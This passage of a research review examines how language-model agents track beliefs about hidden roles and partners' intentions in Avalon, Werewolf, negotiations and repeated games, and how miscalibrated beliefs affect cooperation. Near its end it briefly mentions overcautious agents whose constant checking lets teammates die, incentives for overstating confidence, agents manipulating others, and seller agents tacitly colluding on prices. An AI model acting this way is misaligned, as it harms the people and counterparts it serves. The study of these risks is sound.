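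An evaluator can test stated probabilities for calibration with enough cases whose outcomes are known, but those cases must resemble the ones in which someone will rely on the probabilities. Joshi notes that operators increasingly let an agent act alone when its confidence is above some threshold and call in a human otherwise. These operators need to know how often the agent is right when it is confident and about to act. Captures are a selected sample of such cases, so they are relevant to this decision even though they are a poor guide to general calibration. With a threshold of 50%, all 62 of Flash-Lite's confident captures would have gone ahead, and 61 of them were mistakes.

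An evaluator can infer a range for an agent's unstated belief from its actions if the evaluator knows the payoffs and the agent tries to maximize them. In the promise example, relying on the partner is the better choice as long as the probability of an exploiter is below 78%. If the agent lost 8 points to a broken promise instead of 3, the limit would be 33%. An agent that relies on the partner at the lower stakes but not at the higher ones therefore believes the probability is between 33% and 78%. A dislike of risk or a preference for the letter A would make this inference unreliable, so the evaluator should swap the labels and try several stakes.

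An evaluator can calculate the belief-action gap from an agent's stated probability, its action and the payoffs. A small gap shows that the action is consistent with the stated belief, even if that belief is wrong. In the Russian Mafia games, 86% of votes went to the voter's main suspect, but the agents' confident judgments about roles were often wrong. A large gap shows that the stated belief and the action conflict, but not which of them better reflects what the model had inferred.

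Giving an agent a better belief helps show whether its mistakes come from what it believes or from how it chooses a move. GPT-5.4 nearly always chose well in hide-and-seek once Xie and colleagues told it what its opponent really expected, so its main weakness was its belief. The open-weight models that Sobotka and colleagues tested did not consistently earn more with their decoded beliefs in the prompt, even though those beliefs were accurate enough for nearly perfect play in the matrix games, so their weakness was at least partly in choosing moves.

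## Separate belief trackers and training: what improves the beliefs

If an agent chooses well once it has the right belief, improving its beliefs should improve its choices. Developers can have a separate program update the beliefs, or they can train the language model to do it.

A separate belief tracker usually works in three steps. The language model turns the conversation into evidence in a fixed format, such as "player 2 accuses player 5". A probabilistic model in ordinary code then updates the probability of each hidden fact. Finally, the agent receives the new probabilities in its prompt, or the code acts on them directly. The beta reputation scores in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations came from a simple tracker of this kind.

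### A factor graph that plays Avalon

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent called GRAIL that plays six-player Avalon. Four players are Good and two are Evil, and only the Evil players know who is who. In each round, the players discuss and vote on a party to send on a quest. The party's members then vote secretly, and the quest fails if any of them votes for failure. Good wins after three successful quests, and Evil wins after three failed ones.

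Players can infer a lot from the rules alone. Suppose two of five players are Evil. Alice and Bob fail a quest, then Carol and Dave fail another. Each pair must contain one Evil player, so Eve is certainly Good, and each of the others is Evil with probability 1/2. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 got this puzzle wrong.

GRAIL handles such reasoning with a *factor graph*, a network that connects unknown quantities (here, the players' roles) to functions called factors. Each factor scores combinations of values, and the product of all the factors scores a complete assignment of roles. GRAIL combines three sources of information:

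- One factor equals 1 if exactly two players are Evil and 0 otherwise, which eliminates every other assignment.
- Each player has a factor that gives the probability that they are Evil, based on all the parties, votes and quest results so far. A small neural network supplies this probability. The researchers trained it with a dataset of over 100,000 recorded games, without any dialogue.
- The conversation sets a prior for each player. The language model reads the chat and GRAIL's current belief, then answers only whether the belief should be higher, lower or the same. The code converts these answers to 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β and 0.5.

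If β is 0.1, the answer "higher" multiplies the odds that a player is Evil by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, however persuasive the conversation was. The researchers kept β near zero in early rounds and used lower values for smaller models. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the accuracy of GRAIL's beliefs from 0.89 to 0.76 because the model often misjudged the conversation, but with a 405-billion-parameter model, accuracy hardly changed.

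Fixed rules turn GRAIL's beliefs into actions. GRAIL always approves the first party. After that, it votes for a party only if it assigns every member a higher probability of being Good than Evil. The language model writes the messages but doesn't choose the votes, so the votes cannot contradict the beliefs.

To compare agents, Rahimirad and colleagues had teams of four identical Good agents play 20 games against each of four Evil teams.

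| Good team | Wins in 80 games |
|---|---|
| GRAIL with GPT-4.1 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 57 |
| ReCon, a prompting method, with GPT-4.1 | 34 |
| o4-mini | 30 |

GRAIL's lead over ReCon is the clearest evidence for the hybrid design, since both used GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-R1 won almost as often as GRAIL but generated more than ten times as much text. GRAIL still won 75% of games with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and no information from the conversation, so the graph and the voting rules can account for most of its success.

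The researchers also had three agents join one human against two human Evil players, without telling the humans that agents were present. Teams with GRAIL won 10 of 15 games, and teams with o4-mini won 4 of 15. The difference is large, but with so few games it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054).

Rahimirad and colleagues checked calibration only for the neural network. After they adjusted its outputs, it was right more often than its confidence implied, and they considered this underconfidence desirable. The check doesn't extend to GRAIL's final beliefs because of how GRAIL combines the factors. Calculating the probability that a player is Evil requires adding up the scores of all the assignments in which that player is Evil. GRAIL instead searches for the most likely assignment, so its belief about a player depends only on the best-scoring assignment with that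 player Evil and the best-scoring one with that player Good.

For example, suppose a Good agent sees two of its five fellow players fail a quest, and Evil players sabotage quests 70% of the time.

| | Correct probability of being Evil | Belief from the best assignments only |
|---|---|---|
| Each player on the failed quest | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Each of the other three | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Implied number of Evil players | 2.00 | 2.43 |

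Both sets of numbers lead to the same votes. But the second set adds up to 2.43 in a game with two Evil players, so its numbers can't all be correct probabilities.

### Hard and soft constraints

*CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses no training. GPT-4.1 mini converts each event and statement into a constraint on who can have which role. A solver then goes through every possible assignment of roles. Hard constraints eliminate assignments, and soft constraints make some of the remaining ones more likely.

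| Constraint | Example | Effect on an assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence (hard) | The game reveals that last night's victim was a bystander | Eliminated if it gives the victim another role |
| Phenomenon (hard) | A quest received two votes for failure | Eliminated if fewer than two of the party are Evil |
| Assertion (soft) | "I am Percival" | Score multiplied by a large weight if the claim is true in it |
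| Hypothesis (soft) | A mild suspicion, or a vote against a party | Score raised slightly if the suspicion is true in it |

For each assignment that survives the hard constraints, the solver computes

score = (product of the weights of true assertions) × (1 + sum of the weights of true hypotheses)

and divides by the total of all the scores to get a probability.

The main test used recorded games of six-player Avalon between humans. The games included special roles such as Merlin, who knows which players are Evil, and Percival, who knows that one of two players is Merlin. The table shows the average probability each method assigned to players' true roles, from three points of view.

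| Method | Ordinary Good player | Percival | Outside observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, hard constraints only | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Solver, hard and soft constraints | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o mini with the solver's answers | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Random guessing | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Most of the solver's accuracy came from hard constraints. For an ordinary Good player, statements and votes together added only 0.04. In the simpler game of Mafia, the solver barely beat random guessing from a bystander's point of view (0.74 against 0.69).

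GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all did worse than random guessing. Scores this low suggest that the models had trouble with both the inference and producing sensible probabilities for several roles at once. All five models date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not apply to current ones.

The row for GPT-4o mini with the solver's answers shows a weakness in the last step of the hybrid design, where the language model can override the tracker's output and make even a good tracker of little use. As an ordinary Good player, GPT-4o mini could have scored 0.60 by copying the probabilities in its prompt, but it scored 0.12.

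Xu and colleagues describe the solver's probabilities as calibrated, but their measure cannot test this, because exaggerated confidence can score higher than accurate probabilities. Suppose a player has a 60% chance of being Merlin and a 40% chance of being Percival. An agent that reports those probabilities scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while an agent that claims to be certain of Merlin scores 0.60. With a Brier score, the agent that reports the accurate probabilities would do better.

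### A belief layer that helps for unclear reasons

Gao and colleagues tested whether a tracker changes the outcome of nine-player Werewolf, with every player run by a DeepSeek model. Their belief layer keeps a probability for each possible role of each player. After an event such as a vote or a claim, it computes

change in log odds = weight of the evidence × direction × credibility of the source

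The researchers set these values by hand, so the result only resembles a Bayesian update. Agents see a summary of the beliefs, such as the top suspects, and their instructions describe it as a subjective signal.

In the main comparison, the researchers played 200 pairs of games, each with one game that included the beliefs and one that didn't. Both games in a pair used the same random seed, the number the software uses to generate chance events. The researchers also ran games in which only one side saw the beliefs.

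| Who saw the beliefs | Games | Good side's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 0.205 |
| Everybody | 200 | 0.390 |
| Good side only | 150 | 0.253 |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 0.313 |

With the layer's beliefs, the good side won 58 games that it lost without them, and lost 21 that it won without them. That difference would be very unlikely by chance alone (p < 0.001). Yet agents acted against the layer's top suspect only about 21% of the time.

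That low rate combines both sides, so it does not show that everybody ignored the layer. The good side's actions matched the beliefs 37% of the time when only that side saw them, compared with 9% for the werewolves when only they saw them. The werewolves' lower rate is unsurprising because the top suspect was usually on their own team. An agent could also use the beliefs without targeting the top suspect, for instance by ruling out an unlikely suspect.

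Showing the layer to the werewolves alone raised the good side's win rate by 11 percentage points, more than twice the standard error. This result is harder to explain, because if the layer worked by helping agents work out roles, it should help whichever side sees it. Perhaps werewolves that had just read a list of their own teammates gave themselves away when they spoke, but nobody has tested this. The 6-point gap between the two one-sided conditions is only slightly larger than its standard error, so their order may be due to chance.

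The baseline may also have been unusually weak. For the games without beliefs, Gao and colleagues removed the content of a prompt designed around beliefs but kept its structure, which could have confused the agents. They conclude that the cause of the improvement is unresolved.

The witch's behaviour offers a partial explanation for the net gain of 37 wins. Witches without beliefs poisoned 29 players, including 22 on their own side, while witches with beliefs poisoned 11 players, including 4 on their own side. They killed seven werewolves in both conditions, so the belief layer seems to have made them more cautious without helping them find more werewolves. Even if each of the 18 avoided mistakes had saved a game, they would account for only about half of the gain.

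The layer's low average Brier score, 0.160, doesn't settle the matter either, because it includes the beliefs of werewolves, who know which players are werewolves. Suppose a third of the scored beliefs belonged to werewolves and were perfect, and good players gave every other player the starting probability of 3/8. The average would be 0.156, even though the good players had learned nothing. When only the good side saw the beliefs, its top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with about 38% for a random pick.

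Giving agents beliefs from an unrelated game in the same format would be a useful control. If the win rate rose as much, the content of the beliefs could not be the cause. Telling agents to follow the beliefs more closely had little effect. In 80 pairs of games, the share of actions matching the beliefs rose from 25% to 28%, and the good side's win rate went from 0.412 to 0.362, a difference that could be due to chance.

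### Tracking what a negotiator wants

In negotiation, offers and messages can both be evidence of what the other side wants. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) combines them in one tracker. The tracker uses a fixed set of hypotheses about how much a counterpart cares about each issue and which options it prefers.

The tracker treats an offer as support for a hypothesis if, under that hypothesis, the offer would be worth about what a negotiator should be asking for at that stage. It assumes that this target follows a pattern of concessions over time. For messages, GPT-4.1 extracts what the speaker favours or opposes. If one hypothesis gives an issue half of the total importance and another a fifth, the statement "this issue matters to us" favours the first by 2.5 to 1. The tracker multiplies the two kinds of evidence,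 which counts the same information twice if a message merely explains the offer it comes with.

For each method, the researchers ran 500 negotiations over a sports facility, with six parties and five issues. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone.

| How agents estimated preferences | All six agreed, only the leader estimating | All six agreed, everyone estimating | Leader's estimation error |
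|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker with offers and language | 46% | 62% | 159 |
| Tracker with offers only | 45% | 56% | 189 |
| GPT-4.1 guessing the preferences directly | 40% | 32% | 163 |

Without any explicit estimates, all six parties agreed 37% of the time. Adding language to the tracker clearly reduced the average error but worsened the estimates of one counterpart, the mayor. The increase in agreement from 56% to 62% is about twice its standard error.

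Better estimates explain only part of these results. GPT-4.1's direct guesses were nearly as accurate as the full tracker's on average, but agreement was far lower when all the agents relied on the direct guesses. The error measures only how far the estimated preferences were from the true ones, not whether the tracker's probabilities were calibrated.

Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, do score the probabilities. They used recorded negotiations in which two people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person privately ranks the three items, so there are six possible rankings. A "teacher" system has an 8-billion-parameter Llama model score how well the dialogue so far fits each ranking, then converts the scores into probabilities. Cui and Lin trained a "student" model of the same size to write out such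 probabilities itself before each action. Training one model to reproduce another system's output is called *distillation*.

| System | Brier score over 1,054 turns (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.085 |
| Student | 0.114 |
| Equal probability for all six rankings | 0.139 |
| Model trained directly on the true rankings | 0.163 |
| Prompted 70-billion-parameter model | 0.194 |

The 70-billion-parameter model's probabilities came from five sampled answers, which adds noise. That noise can account for at most 0.028 of its score, so even without it, the model would have scored worse than if it had assigned equal probabilities.

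The student did better than assigning equal probabilities to every ranking, but it was badly overconfident. It gave the ranking it rated most likely an average probability of 72.5%, and that ranking was correct only 51.8% of the time.

The student's stated beliefs also had almost no influence on its actions, although distillation had taught it to produce both. When Cui and Lin replaced its probabilities with complete certainty in the true ranking, its action changed on 1.5% of turns. Certainty in a wrong ranking changed it on 1.8%. A student trained without beliefs was slightly better at predicting whether people would accept or reject offers.

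The teacher rereads the whole dialogue at every turn instead of updating its beliefs one message at a time, so the language model itself combines most of the evidence. When Cui and Lin had it score only the newest message and multiply the result into the previous belief, as in a textbook Bayesian update, the probabilities became worse than giving every hypothesis equal probability, and they kept getting worse as the dialogue went on. A language model's score for how well a sentence fits a hypothesis is not a reliable likelihood.

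### Training on probabilities and on Bayesian answers

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to predict an opponent's next move in hide-and-seek, with the opponent's true probability as the target. When the prompt included the opponent's type and settings, training cut the average squared error from 0.081 to 0.010, below the 0.059 for always answering 50%. But a real agent seldom has that information. On a new set of games, removing it raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052.

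Training then continued in two ways for the same number of steps. One version always saw the opponent's details, and the other saw them in only half of its examples. When tested without the details, the first had an error of 0.0493 and the second 0.0337, or typical misses of about 22 and 18 percentage points. Predictions improved for the more advanced learning opponents but got worse for the simplest one. All these tests used recorded games, so they don't show whether the model would play better.

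Training a model to give consistent answers is not enough to make its forecasts accurate. In a separate training run that rewarded accurate probabilities, the parts of the model's answers agreed with one another more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts were worse than always answering 50%.

*Bayesian teaching* trains a model to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule. Qiu and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* and concluded that models can apply the skill in new domains. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without such training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

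In the main task, an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds, then learns which one the user prefers. The user has fixed, hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. A Bayesian program assigns a probability to every possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities after each round. The language model learns from the program's recommendations, including the wrong ones the program makes while it still has little information about the user.

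In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared training on a Bayesian program's recommendations with training on the flights users actually preferred. Gemma 2 9B matched the program's recommendation 84% of the time after the first kind of training and 69% after the second. The untrained model's rate was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

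Measuring agreement with the Bayesian program favours the model trained on it. Still, there is good reason to expect the program's answers to be better training targets, because they depend only on evidence that the model can also see, whereas the true answer depends partly on preferences that the user hasn't yet revealed. The model that Cui and Lin trained on true rankings may have had the same problem, since it learned to pick the right ranking 45% of the time but gave poor probabilities.

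Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded beliefs about the user from both models' activations and found that the Bayes-trained model's beliefs were closer to the program's. When they transferred those beliefs into the model trained on true answers, its recommendations improved, but not to the level of the Bayes-trained model. The remaining gap suggests that Bayesian teaching also improved how the model turns beliefs into choices.

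### What the trackers assume about liars

The users in the flight task choose honestly and never change their minds. Konishi and colleagues' tracker also assumes that negotiators' statements are broadly truthful. These assumptions make the likelihoods easy to specify, but people in hidden-role games and hard bargaining have reasons to violate them.

CSP4SDG is vulnerable in a different way, because it gives an assertion the same large weight whoever makes it. If two assignments are equally likely and the weight is 10, one uncontested claim raises the assignment it supports from 50% to 91%. That is justified only if players are ten times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, and Evil players have a strong incentive to make false claims. The preferred version of the solver also gives a suspicion more weight if accepting it would remove more uncertainty. This measures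 how useful the suspicion would be if it were true, so the solver can give a very specific lie more weight than a vague but true suspicion.

Even flawless arithmetic cannot correct a wrong assumption about how often people lie. Suppose a villager in nine-player Werewolf uses a tracker that assumes the seer announces their role on the first day half the time, each of the three werewolves falsely claims to be the seer 5% of the time, and nobody else makes the claim. When a player claims to be the seer, the tracker computes

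P(seer | claim) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 3 × 0.05) ≈ 0.77

If werewolves actually make the claim 25% of the time, the correct probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 3 × 0.25) = 0.40. Werewolves that know what the tracker assumes can exploit it by claiming more often.

Learning the assumptions from data helps only if future opponents resemble past ones. GRAIL, whose neural network learned from recorded games, separated Good from Evil less confidently against humans than against language-model agents. Rahimirad and colleagues attribute this to people being better at deception. The lower confidence was appropriate if the humans were harder to read, but the researchers did not test whether it matched GRAIL's accuracy against them.

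A tracker can account for uncertainty about how often opponents lie. If the villager's tracker assigned equal probability to false-claim rates of 5% and 25%, it would give the claimant a 53% chance of being the seer. It could update its estimate of the rate after each game, when the roles become known. Konishi and colleagues suggest something similar for negotiation, where a reliability setting would give a party's statements less weight when they conflict with its offers.

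## What miscalibrated beliefs do to cooperation between agents

A wrong belief about a partner harms an agent only if it changes what the agent does. The size of the error an agent can tolerate therefore depends on the stakes.

### When to rely on a partner

Suppose an agent has watched a partner keep or break a few small promises and must now decide whether to rely on it for something bigger. A reliable partner would earn the agent 3 points. An exploiter keeps half of its small promises but is sure to break this one, which would cost the agent 9. If p is the probability that the partner is an exploiter, relying is worth

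3 × (1 − p) − 9 × p = 3 − 12p

and declining is worth nothing, so the agent should rely only if p is below 0.25. In general, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. With a possible loss of 297 points instead of 9, it would be 1%.

After two kept promises and a broken one, the Bayesian agent's probability is 0.409, so it declines to rely on the partner. An agent still anchored at 0.1 relies on the partner and expects to gain 1.8 points, when it should expect to lose 1.91.

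Too much suspicion also loses points. After one broken promise and then four kept ones, the probability is 0.161 and relying is worth 1.07 points, which an agent that never forgives gives up. After ten kept promises, it gives up 2.95 points each time.

The next table shows what different agents would earn on average from a new partner after watching three small promises, if one partner in five is an exploiter.

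| Agent | When it relies | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Knows each partner's type | Partner is reliable | 2.40 |
| Bayesian | All three promises kept | 1.83 |
| Overlooks one broken promise | At least two promises kept | 1.48 |
| Always says 0.2 | Always | 0.60 |
| Suspects everybody | Never | 0 |

The agent that always says 0.2 is calibrated but earns only a third as much as the Bayesian.

An error matters only if it puts the agent on the wrong side of the 0.25 threshold. An agent that says 0.01 when the right probability is 0.2 still relies, as it should. One that says 0.2 when the right probability is 0.3 makes the wrong choice, although its error is about half as large. Accuracy therefore matters most near the threshold, where a small error can reverse the decision, but small errors never lose many points. A wrong choice loses 12 times the distance between the right probability and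 the threshold, which is 0.6 points in this case and 1.91 for the anchored agent.

The threshold is higher when the agent will meet the partner again, because relying on the partner once shows whether it is an exploiter. If an exploiter betrays at the first opportunity and the agent then stops relying on it, relying for up to n rounds has an expected payoff of 3n(1 − p) − 9p, and the threshold becomes n / (n + 3). With three rounds left, the threshold is 0.5, so the agent should still rely on the partner when p is 0.409.

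### Partners that protect a reputation

A patient exploiter would cooperate for a while before betraying its partner. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, worked out how long such an exploiter might cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, rational players both defect in that round because it can't affect later play. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

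Suppose one player thinks there is a small chance that its partner can only play tit for tat. If the partner is free to choose, defecting first would reveal this, and both would then defect until the end. While many rounds remain, the partner earns more by imitating tit for tat. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on that small chance but not on the length of the game.

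With the payoffs used earlier (3, 0, 5 and 1) and a 10% chance of tit for tat, their formula implies that neither player defects while more than 63 rounds remain, at least in equilibria where no other equilibrium would be better for both players. The authors say their limits are loose, but most of the prisoner's dilemma experiments with language models lasted 10 to 30 rounds, too few for this guarantee to apply. Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well.

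While the partner is imitating tit for tat, its cooperation is not evidence of its type. After a hundred cooperative rounds, a well-calibrated player should still put the chance that the partner is a genuine tit-for-tat player at 10%. An agent that applied the likelihoods from the promise example would be far too trusting, since ten kept promises would lower its estimate of the probability that the partner is an exploiter from 0.2 to 0.0004.

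*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) identifies a condition under which players learn to predict each other. Each player in an endlessly repeated game starts with beliefs about the others' strategies and updates them by Bayes' rule. The condition is, roughly, that no player has ruled out in advance what actually happens. Giving the opponent's true strategy some positive probability, however small, is enough. The players' predictions then become accurate in the long run. If the players also know their own payoffs and choose their best strategies, play approaches an equilibrium.

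An agent can fail this condition even if its arithmetic is correct. Suppose it believes that exploiters break half of all promises, large or small, and that reliable partners break 5%. With the same stakes, it should rely on its partner whenever it thinks the probability that the partner is an exploiter is below 0.444. But its actual partner keeps every small promise and breaks every large one.

The agent starts with a probability of 0.2 that its partner intends to betray it. It relies on the partner and loses 9 points, which raises the probability to 0.714. Two kept promises lower it to 0.409, so the agent relies on the partner again and loses again. From then on, the agent always resumes relying on the partner after three or four kept promises, and the partner betrays it every time.

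An agent that assigned even a 1% prior probability to its partner being the kind that keeps small promises but breaks large ones would lose to such a partner once and never rely on it again. But it would also give up on an honest partner that accidentally broke one large promise, because the two kinds of partner behave almost identically in small matters.

The extreme answers in Jhang's tests suggest that language models may fail the condition more directly, since Bayes' rule can never revise a probability of exactly zero. Careful priors can't always solve the problem either. *Impossibility of predicting*, which builds on Kalai and Lehrer's work, describes very simple games with private information in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately.

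### Why correct predictions do not guarantee cooperation

Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, proved that if every player makes calibrated forecasts and chooses the best reply to them for the current round, the long-run pattern of play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, the players act as if an umpire had told each of them only its own move, much as a traffic light directs drivers, and no player could gain by disobeying.

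In every round where a player chose move A, A was the best reply to the player's forecast. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the opponent's actual moves across those rounds match the average forecast. A move that is best against each of several forecasts is also best against their average, so the player could not have gained by playing a single other move in all of those rounds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is a player's best choice whatever they expect the other to do. Two calibrated players who consider only the current round will therefore always defect. Each can predict the other's defection with 100% confidence and get a perfect Brier score of 0, but they will each earn 1 point per round instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

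Looking ahead can help players do better, but only if the game gives them a reason to cooperate. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes that when the number of rounds is common knowledge, players defect in every round of every correlated equilibrium. It also shows that a very small departure from this common knowledge makes cooperation possible. When there is no known end, cooperation and permanent defection can both be equilibria, and the players' expectations are correct in either one.

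More knowledge can end cooperation. In one of Kreps and colleagues' examples, a player knows that its partner is free to defect, but the partner doesn't know that the player knows this. The partner keeps imitating tit for tat, and the player pretends to be fooled because that gives it a higher payoff. Neither has a false belief about the other's type. If the partner's freedom to defect became common knowledge, both would defect from the first round.

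Calibration is also weak evidence that a player understands its opponent. Foster and Vohra proved that a player can stay calibrated whatever its opponent does, using an algorithm that randomizes its forecasts and needs no information about the opponent's aims. In one of their examples, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wants the coins to match while the other wants them to differ. Each player forecasts a 50% chance of heads from the other in every round, and both alternate between tails and heads. Their forecasts are calibrated, but the coins always match, so the player who wants them to differ loses every round.

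In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) use small games to separate the cooperation failures that better understanding can fix from those it can't. In one game, two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between two problems. Column always prefers the first problem, while Row mostly wants to work on the same problem as Column. If both choose the first, each gets 1. But if Row thinks there is more than about a 48% chance that Column will choose the second, Row chooses the second. Column still chooses the first, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. Row could have avoided this by knowing Column's preference, whereas players in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma defect even though they already know everything relevant.

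### Harms that experiments have measured

The clearest evidence that inaccurate beliefs reduce cooperation comes from Sarker and colleagues' negotiations with a hidden saboteur. In one comparison, agents received the same advice on using trust scores, but some had scores they had formed themselves with the free-form method, while others had random numbers. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

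| Honest parties | Model | No scores or advice | Random scores with advice | Own scores with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard bargainers, two flexible | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0 | 46.5 | 47.0 |
| Two hard bargainers, two flexible | Grok 4.1 Fast | 41.5 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| One hard bargainer, three flexible | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 33.5 | 52.5 |
| One hard bargainer, three flexible | Grok 4.1 Fast | 45.5 | 55.5 | 68.5 |

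With one hard bargainer, the deal rate was higher when agents had their own scores than when they had random ones, by 19 points for Gemini and 13 for Grok. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. With two hard bargainers, the gain was almost zero for Gemini and only 7 points for Grok. Agents with random scores did not clearly do worse than agents with no scores, so the measured harm is that they missed the gain from having their own scores.

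False suspicion also appeared in the votes. When an offer was good enough for the voter, agents accepted it 46–58% of the time if they trusted the proposer and 19–42% if they distrusted it. Most of the distrusted proposals came from the saboteur, except for Gemini with the rubric method, where the saboteur made only 27–30% of them and honest hard bargainers made most of the rest. Distrust may not have caused all of these rejections, because a hard bargainer's offers are likely to be less generous even when acceptable.

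Chen's escape game measures both kinds of error, because agents can die from a wrong answer or because nobody submits one. The table covers the runs in which the scripted teammate made errors. The last two columns combine Chen's survival rates with the causes of death.

| Model | Checks per game | Agents lost because nobody submitted | Agents lost to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.87 | 11% | 5% |
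| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.71 | 12% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.75 | 14% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.91 | 20% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.31 | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.61 | 56% | 1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash agents almost eliminated deaths from wrong answers by checking constantly, but more than half of them died because nobody acted. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy. That is right wherever delay is harmful, as it is by design in this game, but a task where waiting does no harm would favour the cautious model. The six models also differ in ability and boldness, so comparing them can't show that distrust caused the indecision.

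The best amount of trust also depended on how often the partner failed. With a reliable teammate, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.79 coins per agent per game and Sonnet 3.08. When the teammate made errors in games 1 and 5, Gemini's average fell to 1.86 and Sonnet's to 2.70.

There is less evidence that others exploit trusting agents. Shi and colleagues measured lasting payoff gaps between models that seem to interpret promises differently, but false promises can explain only part of those gaps. The Werewolf experiments showed that when a trusted wolf accuses a player, observers become more suspicious of that player, but not how many games the observers lose as a result.

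### Harms that researchers have only inferred

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues sort failures between AI agents into three types: agents with the same goal fail to coordinate, agents with different goals come into conflict, or agents collude when they should compete. The causes they list include private information and difficulty establishing trust and credible commitments. They also argue that making each agent faithful to its owner cannot prevent conflict when the owners' interests diverge. Developers mostly test systems in isolation, which would miss these failures.

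In theory, false suspicion can lead to a lasting failure to cooperate. In Dafoe and colleagues' version of the Stag Hunt, two hunters each get 1 if both hunt the stag. A hunter who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2, and hunting hares always pays 0. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile only if the other hunter is at least 55% likely to join in. If two willing hunters each put that chance at 50%, both hunt hares, which seems to confirm their doubts. Hammond and colleagues note that groups of AI agents already trade valuable assets and recommend actions to military commanders, where similar mistakes could do far more damage. The experiments with language models have measured lost points and missed deals, not damage of that kind.

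Rules that let an agent act alone when it is confident enough are also risky because the agent can be confident but wrong, as in the mistaken captures in Regent Chess. If a successful action gains 3 points and a failed one loses 9, an operator should allow the action when its chance of success is at least 75%. Suppose the agent is as overconfident as the agents in the Russian Mafia games, with 89.6% confidence and 61.4% accuracy. The operator would expect to gain 1.75 points per action but would lose 1.63 on average.

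An operator can reduce this risk by replacing the agent's stated confidence with its past success rate at that confidence level. But the past rate may stop applying once the rule is in place. Training that rewards an agent for finishing tasks without asking for help also rewards overstating confidence. A counterpart that knows the rule can keep small promises until the agent's confidence passes the threshold. These predictions are based on incentives, and the games described here did not test them.

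Better models of other agents could also help an agent manipulate them. Dafoe and colleagues point out that coercion depends on knowing a target's weaknesses, and that agents who learn to recognize honest messages also learn what makes a message seem honest.

In bargaining, the same knowledge can either create value or only transfer it from one side to the other. Suppose a seller who will accept at least $80 makes one final offer to a buyer who would pay at most either $85 or $100.

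| Share of buyers who would pay $100 | Seller's best price without knowing the limit | Average seller gain | Average buyer gain | Seller's gain when it knows the limit | Buyer's gain then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $100 | $10 | $0 | $12.50 | $0 |
| One in five | $85 | $5 | $3 | $8 | $0 |

In the first market, knowing the buyer's limit saves deals that would have failed. In the second market, every deal would have gone through anyway, so the knowledge only moves $3 from the average buyer to the seller.

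Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that broad improvements in cooperative skill are beneficial on balance. They argue that when everyone gets better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, while gains in cooperation add up. This is plausible if both sides improve together, but the gains in coercion don't cancel out for a buyer whose agent is much weaker than the seller's. Skilled cooperation can also harm outsiders. For example, sellers' agents that infer each other's intentions well might keep prices high for buyers without discussing them.

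### Commitments, shared records and checks

An agent has less need to infer its partner's intentions if betrayal is unprofitable. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a conditional commitment in the prisoner's dilemma. If one player binds itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the second player gets 3 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The second player only needs to be confident that the commitment will hold, whatever it thinks of its partner's character. They suggest creating that confidence through means such as contracts, trusted third parties and secure hardware.

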